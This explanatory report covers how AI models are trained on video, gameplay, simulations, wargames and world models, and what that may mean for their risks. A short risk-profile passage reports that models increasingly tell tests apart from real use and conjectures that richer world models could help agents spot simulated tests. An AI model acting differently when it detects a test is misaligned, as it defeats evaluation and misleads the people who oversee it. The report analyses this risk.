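# Training AI on video, games, simulations and wargames, and how it may change a model's risks

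## What does it mean to train a model on something other than text?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights, and it learns mostly from text that people wrote. Developers also train neural networks on video, on recordings of people playing games, in simulators and wargames, and in artificial worlds that other neural networks generate. The results include robot controllers, self-driving software, game-playing agents and general-purpose models that handle both words and images. The basic procedure is the same in each case. The network produces an output, a formula measures how good it was, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that later outputs score better.

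A model's behaviour depends on what it is trained to do as well as on its data, though people often describe these systems by their data alone ("it learned from video"). Two networks that both take in pixels can learn quite different behaviour if one is trained to predict the next frame of a football match and the other to win a football video game.

### Prediction, imitation and reward

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. A language model learns to guess the next piece of text. A person could do the same exercise by covering the last word of each line in a newspaper, guessing it and then looking. Nobody has to mark the guesses, because the newspaper already contains the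 answers.

In *imitation learning*, a model learns to reproduce behaviour found in recorded data, much as an apprentice baker might copy each fold of the dough before knowing what makes good bread. Imitation is a form of prediction, in which the model predicts what the expert did next and the recording provides the correct answer. Yang (2026) notes in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that expert demonstrations are expensive to collect, and that models trained only on them often fail in situations the demonstrations never covered.

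In *reinforcement learning* (RL), a model tries actions and gets scores for them instead of being shown the correct answers. Training makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. A commuter who tries different routes for a month and settles on the quickest has done a simple form of RL. The score is called the *reward*, and it is a single number, which for the commuter might be minutes saved. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the learner observes to what it does, such as taking the tunnel when the bridge is busy. In an AI agent, the policy is a neural network, and its input may be a screen of pixels or a page of text. Developers also use RL to train chatbots after pretraining, rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, such as the result of a calculation.

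Researchers describe RL as a loop. In Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state *s* at each step and takes an action *a*. One step later it receives a reward *r* and is in a new state *s′*. Yang separates the state from the observation *o*, because an agent seldom sees everything (a player sees only one screen of the map). Yang also writes *T* for the rule that produces the next state from the current state and the action. The kinds of data below differ mainly in which of these variables they contain and in who or what supplies *T*.

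### Five kinds of data

Passive video contains only observations. A clip may show a hand tipping a glass, but it doesn't record the commands that moved the hand. For *V-JEPA 2*, a project at Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of passive video, most of it from YouTube. A training example is a short clip, 16 frames long in the basic set-up, with patches missing for the model to infer. The team also used still photographs, repeating each one 16 times and treating it as a video in which nothing happens.

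Action-labelled recordings add the action, *a*. In *AceAction-5M*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled about 5,000 hours of human play from 42 games. Each example pairs a run of frames from the player's point of view with a log of which keys and mouse buttons were down and how far the mouse moved. In the play the team recorded itself, the log has an entry every 62.5 milliseconds. Each example also includes written instructions, ranging from the whole task (approach a building, scout the entrance, fight, fall back to cover) to single manoeuvres. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, generated those instructions from the recordings, so even a gameplay dataset can contain a good deal of text from another model.

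For a robot, the equivalent training example pairs camera images with motor commands. These data are scarce. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, notes that developers cannot scrape robot logs from the web and have to gather them by running physical machines. Game data are easier to collect, though most gameplay videos online leave out the player's inputs. The 71,000 hours in *NitroGen* (2026) come from videos in which players display a picture of their controller on screen, which lets software read the button presses.

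A simulator, including an ordinary video game, makes a new training example whenever an agent acts, rather than drawing on a fixed stock. In RL, each example consists of what the agent observed, what it did, the reward it got and what it observed next. In a shooting game, these might be a frame, "turn left and fire", one point for a hit and the following frame. People wrote the transition function *T*, the rules that determine what happens after each action. In a commercial 3D game, according to Tran (2026) in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, these rules take millions of lines of code for gravity, collisions and lighting. Because each action takes so few resources, agents can practise on an enormous scale, and Yang links AI's superhuman results, from the Go program AlphaGo onwards, to environments like these. The code may still differ from reality in ways that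 matter, which researchers call the sim-to-real gap.

Wargames are harder to define, because a person may decide what happens next. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines wargames in *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023) as representations of conflict whose players make decisions and respond to what follows. NATO's wargaming handbook lists three elements: the players' decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes three ways to decide the outcome of a move. Rigid adjudication uses fixed rules and tables, free adjudication relies on referees' professional judgement, and semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead referee overrule them.

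Epstein's own test bed, which uses AI referees and scripted players, shows what one record can contain. A player proposes an action in words, with its claimed odds of success, the arguments for and against it, and the effects it would have. The referee sets a target number, a roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome, and the log records the ruling and the referee's reasoning. When Epstein had the same AI referees rule again on the same actions with the same die rolls, they changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 14 to 16 per cent under free adjudication. Epstein was studying evaluation and does not regard the test bed as a professional wargame, but the result suggests that a model in training would get a noisier reward from free adjudication than from a rulebook.

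Other wargames run entirely in software, and their records look more like game logs. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) uses replays from a Chinese platform called MiaoSuan, where tens of thousands of people and more than 1,000 AI agents have played against each other. The benchmark turns the replays into test questions for language models, but a developer could also train a model on them.

### World models

With the fifth kind of data, a neural network supplies *T*. This network, called a *world model*, is trained to predict how an environment changes in response to actions. Its training examples contain past observations, an action and what came next. It can then produce examples for training another model. These have the same form as a simulator's, except that the network predicts the next observation and sometimes the reward. When real trials are slow or dangerous, Yang wants agents to practice mostly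 inside world models, with occasional checks against reality. For instance, an agent learning to use a computer could make its mistakes in a world model's imitation of the computer rather than in someone's real bank account.

In a Stanford brief, Zhang and colleagues explain that a language model predicts what comes next in text, while a world model predicts what happens if someone opens the door. They suggest testing a world model by moving an object, leaving the scene, and coming back to see whether the object is still there. In a conventional game it will be, because a programmer made sure of it, but a world model has to have learned that objects stay put.

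The idea that thinking works by running a small-scale model of reality is older than AI. The British psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed it in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). For example, an engineer can design a bridge mentally and conclude that it will carry a train, without building several bridges to test them. Craik added that a model need not look like the thing it models. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor tracked the water level using pulleys and levers that looked nothing like the sea.

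Modern designs differ on roughly that point. A *generative* world model produces an image of the next moment. In Google DeepMind's Genie 3, when the user turns left, the network draws the resulting frame, which becomes part of the input for the next one. Other designs, of which V-JEPA 2 is the best known, predict an abstract representation, a list of numbers that summarises the scene without depicting it. Assran and colleagues argue that the path of a moving object is predictable and worth learning, while the exact position of every blade of grass is neither, yet a network that draws the scene has to model the grass anyway. After its first stage of training, on passive video, V-JEPA 2 could fill in missing parts of a scene but could not take actions into account. The team added that ability with less than 62 hours of robot recordings.

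Researchers have not settled which approach is better, or even what counts as a world model. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), agrees that perfect pixels should not be the goal, but still sees a use for reconstructing the image, because it reveals what information the compressed representation has lost. This matters for oversight as well as engineering, because people can notice when a car has vanished from a generated frame, but they can learn nothing from a list of numbers until another system acts on it.

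### The grid of data and training signal

Most of these cases can be classified by whether the data consist of words or of pixels and actions, and by whether the model learns by predicting the data or by earning a reward.

| | Predict the data | Earn a reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Words** | A chatbot's pretraining | A language model that gets a reward for winning a board game played in text |
| **Pixels and actions** | A video predictor | An RL agent in a 3D game |

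Imitation learning belongs in the "predict" column because the model predicts somebody's actions. The grid describes stages of training, and a finished system may have gone through several. A chatbot, for example, usually starts with pretraining and then goes through RL. One system's output can also become another's training data. GameNGen, a video predictor that Zhang and colleagues mention among the forerunners of AceAction-5M, was trained on recordings of an RL agent playing the shooting game *Doom*.

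"Non-text" and "simulated" are different properties. A YouTube video of a street is non-text but involves no simulation. A language model can also learn from a simulation entirely through text. Suppose it plays chess by receiving "knight to f3" and writing a move in reply, while a short program keeps track of the board and gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The model is acting inside a simulation and learning from the consequences, much as the *Doom* agent did, although all its inputs and outputs are words. Many wargames also work this way.

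If an agent learns to bluff in a 3D game, the visual input may have had little to do with it. The natural comparison is a language model trained with rewards on a text-based bluffing game.

### The parts of a risk profile

A model's *risk profile* covers the harms it could cause, how likely they are, and how well people can detect and prevent them. It has five parts, and a change in training can improve one while making another worse.

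*Abilities* are what the model can do at its best. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an AI agent that found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition, an ability useful to both defenders and attackers. *Tendencies* are what the model does when it has several options, such as admitting a mistake or hiding it. A model may be very good at deceiving people but rarely do it.

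*Legibility* is how easily people can tell what a model is doing and why. Many language models now reason in words before they answer or act, and a person or another program can read this *chain of thought*. Tran regards models that predict abstract representations as opaque by design, because when one fails, people can see the consequence but have no output to inspect.

*Reach into the physical world* is how directly the model's outputs move things. A person normally decides whether to follow a chatbot's advice, but a robot's motor command takes effect without that check. Software agents also act without someone approving each step, so the difference is one of degree, but a robot's mistakes can injure people directly.

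*Testability* is how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real-world outcomes for general-purpose AI, and says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford found no existing benchmark good enough to judge whether a world model is fit for safety-critical work. Tran worries that an agent with a better internal model of reality might also be better at recognising a simulated test. This is still a conjecture, and the experiment Tran cites to support it used text-only agents.

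## Why do developers want data that is not text?

Text is cheap to collect, and models trained mainly on it can already write software and prove theorems. Developers who also gather video, gameplay and robot logs give three main reasons. They expect to run short of human-written text, they think text leaves out much of how objects move and affect each other, and they see records of what people do as scarce and impossible for competitors to download. These claims need to be tested separately because, for example, a developer might have plenty of text left and still be unable to use it to train a robot to fold a shirt.

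### How much text is left

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. (A token is a piece of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word.) It expected developers to be using all of this text by some point between 2026 and 2032. The date depends partly on how much companies "overtrain", which means using more data than would give the best model for the computing power used. Companies often do this because a small model trained on a lot of data is cheaper to run than a large one trained on less. With fivefold overtraining the text would last until 2027, and with hundredfold overtraining only until 2025.

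The group has revised its forecast before. In 2022 it expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections such as books and scientific papers, and that a model can train on the same text several times without much loss. Villalobos and colleagues also think developers could keep making models larger on a fixed stock of text, and that this could bring gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levelled off. After that, they expect progress to come from AI-generated text, other kinds of data or more efficient learning. Video is therefore only one of the alternatives that a shortage of text would push developers to look for.

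Video also looks surprisingly small when measured in tokens. Epoch counts one second of video as roughly 30 tokens. At that rate, the million hours of video used to train V-JEPA 2 come to about 108 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text stock, and matching the whole stock would take about 2.8 billion hours. The 30-token figure is an assumption, and these estimates depend heavily on it.

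The number of bytes in a dataset is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it. A second of uncompressed high-definition video takes up about 190 million bytes, more than a million times as much as 30 tokens of text, which take up about 150. But most of the video's bytes are repetition. The wall behind a speaker barely changes from one frame to the next, and ordinary compression can remove about 99 per cent of the data with little visible difference. What remains may still be useless for the task. A network would learn very little from an all-night recording of an empty car park, whereas "the ice on the pond is too thin to walk on" takes up fewer than 50 bytes and would need a lot of video to get across. On the other hand, few people could learn to tie a shoelace from a written description. A better measure is how much a dataset improves a particular model at a particular task,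 which developers have to find out by experiment.

### What words leave out

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks large language models are a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). He has often argued that a four-year-old has taken in more bytes of data through the eyes than the largest language models have through text. For the reasons above, that comparison is weak evidence. A better argument is that toddlers don't need to read to learn that unsupported objects fall, and that writers seldom state such facts, even in a recipe that depends on the bowl being the right way up, because their readers already know them.

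LeCun's alternative, the approach behind V-JEPA 2, is still immature. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints in which researchers from LeCun's own circle found current models brittle.

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, puts more emphasis on space. Li's company, World Labs, wants to build models that "perceive, generate, reason, and interact with the 3D world", according to The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*. In the Stanford brief that Li co-wrote, Zhang and colleagues argue that most systems that handle images, audio and video still can't keep track of a coherent environment over time. If they are right, training a chatbot on more pictures will not be enough to give it that ability.

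Li sorts world models into renderers, which produce images, simulators, which keep track of geometry and physics, and planners, which choose actions. Planners are the least mature and renderers are the furthest along commercially, but a renderer can draw a building that looks sound and could never stand up. Training on pixels doesn't guarantee that a model learns physics, and a model trained on text may still learn some. LeCun and Li both founded companies whose value depends on the argument that AI needs more than text, which is a reason to judge that argument by the evidence rather than by their confidence.

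People write about the physical world all the time, but a model that learns from text what to do may still be unable to do it. In 2022 Google researchers built SayCan, in which a language model broke chores into steps for a robot. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the model could work out that cleaning up a spill starts with fetching a rag, and it had enough general knowledge to avoid using a placemat instead. But it couldn't move the arm, so other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements. Most of the later tests show the same gap between working out what to do and managing to do it.

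### Records of action

Pim de Witte runs General Intuition, a start-up that trains models on gameplay. *World Models*, an essay he co-wrote, expresses the value of action data in two formulas. A video model estimates P(x<sub>t+1</sub> | x<sub>t</sub>), the probability of the next frame given the current one. A world model estimates P(s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), the probability of the next state given the current state and the action someone takes.

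A network that learns only by watching can mistake a correlation for a cause. If it is trained on street scenes, it might learn that umbrellas open shortly before the pavement gets wet, and so predict rain whenever someone opens one. Including people's actions in the recorded data only partly solves this, because people mostly open umbrellas when it is about to rain. An agent in a simulator can open an umbrella on a dry day and observe that no rain follows. Simulators would therefore still be useful to a company with an enormous stock of recordings.

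De Witte also argues that neural networks can save computation. A conventional game engine has to calculate each spectator in a football stadium separately, and perhaps each interaction between them. A neural network can produce the whole crowd in a single pass, which takes the same amount of computation however full the stadium is. The saving is real, but it doesn't make the crowd's behaviour correct.

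Robot data are scarce. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explained that someone steers the robot through a task by remote control hundreds of times, and developers then train a model on the recordings. The roboticist had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but the company Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone by adding more demonstrations. This result supports the case for collecting recorded demonstrations.

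People outside the start-ups also see a shortage of data. *Physical AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that the software, hardware and data robots need to navigate changing environments do not yet exist at scale. According to a Thai news report, MGR Online's *แซงหน้า Nvidia! สตาร์ตอัปจีนคว้าอันดับ 1 หุ่นยนต์ระดับโลก*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls data the hardest problem in robotics, and authorities in Beijing and Shenzhen have set up "data factories" to collect it. Zhang and colleagues fear that a few companies will end up controlling this data, and they want publicly funded research to produce open datasets.

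Gameplay appeals to developers because players create records of their actions for fun. General Intuition gets its data from its sister company Medal, whose app lets people save and share clips of their games. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) reports that Medal has more than 17 million monthly players, and the app is on track for 3 billion uploads a year. If the average clip lasted 30 seconds, a year's uploads would total 25 million hours, compared with about 5,000 hours in AceAction-5M.

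De Witte argues that the data suit robots because people play games and operate robots in the same way, by looking at a picture and moving a controller. PocketGamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation* (2026) also reports the company's claim that its models can act in the real world. The controller may well be the same, but games don't usually include physical problems such as a wet cup slipping out of the hand. The size of the collection doesn't show whether the skill transfers to robots.

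### Who has bet on it

Investors have invested large sums on the basis of these arguments. General Intuition turned down a $500 million bid from OpenAI for its game videos, as Dina reported in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (2026). The company raised $133.7 million in its seed round, later $320 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion, and in September 2026 another $220 million at a valuation of $6.2 billion.

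World Labs had raised $1.23 billion by February 2026. The chipmaker AMD then agreed to buy it for about $8.2 billion in stock, and the deal is due to close by the end of the year if regulators approve, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. World Labs already sells a product, Marble, which generates 3D scenes that people can explore. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion and is still at the research stage. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat has given no product plans or dates, according to the Saudi news report *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* in Okaz.

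Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD joined a €267 million funding round for another world-model start-up, Odyssey (The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026). Google DeepMind and Nvidia, which makes the open Cosmos family of world models, fund their own research from within much larger businesses, so no funding round sets a value for it.

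These sums are weak evidence about the technology. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that world models run on, so they gain from any new demand for chips. AMD helped World Labs tune its models for AMD hardware, then invested in the company and later agreed to buy it. De Witte concedes in his essay that Google DeepMind's spending has so far produced "cool videos and 3D worlds", while language models were solving open mathematical problems.

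### Language models in control of robots

Until mid-2026, general-purpose language models were mostly very bad at controlling robots, as we would expect if text left out too much. In tests from July, Anthropic found that models usually failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, and did better when they supervised a pretrained controller. On LIBERO, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the best general-purpose model succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for MolmoAct, a specialised robot model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months later. When Robocurve, an independent evaluator, tested models on placing a block in a bowl, Astra succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5.

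The November test in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) was harder. Nine models took turns controlling a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, a head camera and three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could carry forward only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 41. Astra succeeded in every episode of the toy piano task, the abacus task and the task of fitting a part onto a moving cart.

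In the tests described in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, all nine models could walk a robot to a goal without disturbing a package, but none put a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and only 5 of 90 attempts ended with a dish in the dishwasher rack. Laurente-Ticong reports that grasping was the main difficulty. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had carried it pressed between its palms. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile. These models handle words well, but seven of the nine still broke the dish at least once through mistakes in movement.

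Longer jobs expose more of the weakness. Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November, has 16 complete workflows based on real occupations, such as preparing a drink in a café. When nine models had to control a simulated robot with a realistic body, none finished any workflow, according to a Vietnamese news report, Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*. Claude Fable 5.2 finished five when free-floating grippers and a movable camera replaced the body. Since the jobs were the same, the difficulty seems to come more from working through a body than from planning.

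These results are evidence against the claim that only a specialised model can control a robot. However, the humanoid relied on a separate controller to keep its balance, and Anthropic concluded in July that frontier models could not control humanoids without a pretrained policy. The results show much less about what text alone can teach, because the models also take in images. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, points out that systems still called language models now work with other kinds of data too.

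Specialised robot models also learn from a mix of text and physical data, so the dispute is mostly about how much of each to use. Google made RT-2, for example, by taking a language model that could process images and training it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Pete Florence, chief executive of the robotics company Generalist, says its latest model shows that physical data can produce real generalisation. Florence, who has a commercial interest in the claim, cites a test in which the model removed a sheet of paper covering a bowl, without being told to, before putting a block inside. Robocurve found the next day that Anthropic's Opus 5 could also do this, though it took seven minutes compared with seven seconds for Generalist's model.

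The two kinds of model also fail at different things. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examines RoboDojo, a benchmark whose simulated part has 42 tasks, where Astra briefly ranked first. Astra did very well when the robot had to arrange number tiles into the largest possible number, and poorly when it had to make precise movements. The reverse was true of the best specialised models, so a few more precision tasks could have changed which model ranked first. Better software may close part of the gap without new training data. When Robocurve let Astra adjust the robot's speed and send several commands at once, Astra stood three bottles upright in all 10 attempts, up from 5 of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

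### Seeing and looking ahead

Vision is still a weak point even when no robot is involved. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, which fits the idea that a model loses the relevant detail before it starts to reason.

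Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so it concentrates on weak spots. It uses still images, and only 16 of the questions concern everyday physics, such as gravity or whether a hidden object still exists. The exam gives developers a reason to improve how models see, but little evidence about whether models need to learn from video or action.

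Another approach is to leave the model as it is and let it consult a world model before acting. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested nine models this way. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole and pushing boxes into place. The world model was a copy of the environment, so its forecasts were exact, and at each step the agent could either act or try an action in the copy first. Average success still fell for six of the nine models, and the best, GPT-5, rose only from 47 to 48 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick consulted the copy in almost every task and dropped from 35 to 27 per cent. Forcing agents to simulate before acting made the results even worse.

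The agents often planned again after each simulation without making progress. On a separate set of questions about images, where a video generator supplied the forecasts, they tended to use it to confirm their first guess instead of comparing alternatives, and GPT-5 never used it. These results show that an accurate simulator is not enough if the agent doesn't know when to use it or what to do with its forecasts. They don't show that training inside a simulator would fail, because the models in the study are now old and nobody had trained them to use one. Qian and colleagues suggest using RL to teach agents when and how to use a simulator, with rewards for informative simulations and penalties for needless ones.

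## How does a model learn to act from video?

The agents that Qian and colleagues tested had a list of the moves they could make, but a network that learns from passive video doesn't, because the footage doesn't record actions. A policy has to output actions, so training one on video requires a way to obtain them.

Researchers have tried guessing the actions missing from video, having the network learn its own action labels, adding real actions late in training, and training a policy inside a world model.

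### Guessing the missing actions

OpenAI took the first approach in 2022. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, paid contractors to play *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials from a world made of blocks and build things with them, while software logged their keys and mouse movements. With 1,962 hours of these recordings they trained an *inverse dynamics model*, which watches a clip and works out what the player did at each moment. Training minimises

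−log p(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>N</sub>)

where o<sub>1</sub> to o<sub>N</sub> are the frames of the clip and a<sub>t</sub> is what the player really did at moment t. This penalty is small when the model gave the true action a high probability and large when it didn't. A probability of 90 per cent costs about 0.1, and a probability of 1 per cent costs about 4.6.

The inverse dynamics model sees the frames after moment t as well as those before it, which makes it much easier to work out what the player did at t. If the player's inventory is open in the next frame, the player has probably just pressed the key that opens it. A policy has to choose an action before the next frame exists. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained to imitate the same recordings. The best inverse dynamics model identified 90.6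 per cent of key presses correctly, and further tests suggested that 100 hours of recordings might have been enough.

The team then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web and filtered out footage with logos, players' faces and other clutter, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model filled in the actions, and a policy π learned to imitate them by minimising

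Σ<sub>t</sub> −log π(a<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>)

The penalty is the same, summed over the whole video, but a<sub>t</sub> is now a guess and the policy receives only the frames up to the present. This is ordinary imitation learning with machine-generated labels.

The policy learned to chop down trees, make the logs into planks, swim, hunt, and climb by jumping and placing a block under itself. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the human contractors. It also couldn't be told to make a crafting table, because it had only learned to continue playing as a person might.

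Baker and colleagues then added RL. They first trained the policy further to imitate videos of the start of the game. It then played about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. By the end, it found diamonds in almost 20 per cent of episodes and made the pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Human players with the same goal found diamonds in 15 per cent and made the pickaxe in 12 per cent.

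An agent that began RL with random weights earned almost no reward. To collect one log, a player has to hit the tree for 60 actions in a row, and an agent with a 50% chance of hitting it at each step would succeed about once in 10<sup>18</sup> attempts. Imitation gave the policy habits that let it reach the first rewards, and RL could then build on those habits. The team also had to penalise the policy for drifting too far from its original behaviour during RL, because otherwise it forgot skills such as smelting iron before it needed them.

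### Inventing a set of actions

Video PreTraining depends on people logging their actions in the game the model is learning. But Google DeepMind's *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) used 30,000 hours of online videos of two-dimensional platform games, with no record of which buttons the players pressed.

Their *latent action model* has two halves. The encoder E looks at the frames so far and the next frame, and picks one of eight codes to describe what changed. The decoder D gets the earlier frames and the codes, and has to reconstruct the next frame. In simplified form, the encoder produces

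ã<sub>t</sub> = E(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t+1</sub>)

and training minimises the difference between the real frame x<sub>t+1</sub> and D(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>, ã<sub>1</sub>, …, ã<sub>t</sub>). The method works because the code is so small. A choice among eight options can't describe a picture, so the encoder has to use it for whatever the decoder most needs to know and can't work out from the past. In a platform game, that is often whether the character ran, jumped or stood still. However, nothing in the objective requires the change to be somebody's action. If the most important change in a set of videos were the camera swinging round, the network might spend a code on that.

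A second network, the dynamics model, then learns to produce the next frame from the past frames and a code. It minimises

−log p(z<sub>t+1</sub> | z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>t</sub>, ã<sub>1</sub>, …, ã<sub>t</sub>)

where z is a frame compressed into tokens. After training, the encoder is no longer needed, because a person chooses the codes. New players don't know what code 5 does, but Bruce and colleagues found that it does much the same thing in every scene, so learning the codes is like getting used to an unfamiliar controller. When they trained a smaller model on robot videos and left out the recorded actions, it found codes that moved the arm down, up and left.

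So far this is a world model, not a policy. To get a policy, the team ran the encoder on videos of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never seen, and trained a network to predict the expert's next code. They needed only 200 labelled examples to match the codes to CoinRun's real controls. The resulting policy scored as well as one trained on the expert's true actions. *VideoWorld* (2025) describes two methods from other researchers that use the same idea. LAPO also learns codes by predicting the next frame, and LAPA uses such codes to pretrain robot-control models that take in images and language.

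The first Genie produced about one frame per second and could remember only 16 frames. Google DeepMind (2024) followed it with Genie 2, which turns a single picture into a 3D world that a person or an agent can explore with a keyboard and mouse. The company said little about how it trained the model beyond citing "a large-scale video dataset", according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024), so outsiders can't tell how much of the original method Genie 2 kept. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced a version that runs in real time at 24 frames per second.

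Genie 4, the newest version, came out as a research preview in October 2026 and reached paying subscribers in November. It generates sound and conversation, and users can change the weather or add a character by typing. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), citing the official model page, reported that users can control a scene continuously for about a minute. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reported that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes. Objects may still change position or appearance over long sessions.

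DeepMind is mainly interested in using Genie for robotics and disaster simulation rather than entertainment, according to *Like 2021 with LLMs*, heise online's interview with two members of the Genie team. The company has also presented Genie's worlds as practice grounds for agents such as SIMA, its game-playing agent, since succeeded by SIMA 2. In Genie 4, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash can break a goal into steps, monitor the generated frames and revise the plan when a step fails. Mynavi News describes another experiment, in which Gemini 4 Argon wrote out the steps of a task and Genie 4 showed the humanoid robot Apollo carrying them out in a game of checkers. The demonstration simulated the robot's movements but did not produce the motor commands needed to make them.

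### Choosing by predicted outcome

V-JEPA 2, the Meta model that predicts abstract representations, learns about the world first and about actions afterwards. In the first stage it watches video with patches missing. Assran and colleagues train two networks together, an encoder E that turns video into lists of numbers and a predictor P that fills in the missing ones. They minimise

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖

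where x is the video with patches missing, y is the complete video, and Δ marks where the gaps are. The double bars mean that the differences between the two lists are added up, ignoring whether each is positive or negative. Only the hidden patches count.

The model could meet this objective without learning anything. If the encoder described every video as a list of zeros, the predictor would always be right. To prevent this, the team produces the correct answers with Ē, a slowly updated copy of the encoder that the training step doesn't adjust directly.

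In the second stage, the team freezes the encoder and trains a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. Writing z for the encoder's description of a frame and a for a movement of the arm, the main part of the objective is to minimise

‖P(z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>t</sub>) − z<sub>t+1</sub>‖

so the network learns what the scene will look like, in its own abstract terms, after each movement. (It also receives the arm's position.) Assran and colleagues call the recordings "unlabeled" because nobody had to say what the task was or whether the attempt succeeded. But the recordings do include the position of the arm in every frame, and the team computed each action by subtracting one position from the next. The robot data weren't passive video in the way the YouTube clips were.

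The finished model has no policy. Instead, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the robot searches for the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>H</sub> that minimise

‖P(z<sub>now</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>H</sub>) − z<sub>goal</sub>‖

In other words, it looks for the movements whose predicted result is closest to the photograph.

Suppose a robot has to push a cup across a table, and the encoder describes a scene with just two numbers. (V-JEPA 2 uses about 360,000 for each frame.) The scene is now (3, 0) and the goal photograph is (8, 0). The robot is choosing between two pushes:

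| | Predicted result | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | (7, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Hard push | (9, 6) | 1 + 6 = 7 |

The robot chooses the gentle push. It then takes another picture and compares its options again, so if the cup slid less far than the model predicted, the next push can move it the rest of the way. The second number may be related to the cup tipping over, but nobody told the model that tipping is bad. The robot rejects the hard push because a cup on its side looks different from the cup in the photograph. If the photograph had shown a cup on its side at (9, 6), the robot would have chosen the hard push.

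A real arm can move in too many ways to compare them all. V-JEPA 2 samples a batch of movements at random, keeps the best ones, samples a new batch around them, and repeats the process several times. The predictions don't have to be exact. In one reaching task, the correct movement was about 10 centimetres to one side, and the model rated a movement of about 5 centimetres in the same direction as best. Because the robot observes the scene again after every step, an underestimate like this mostly just slows it down.

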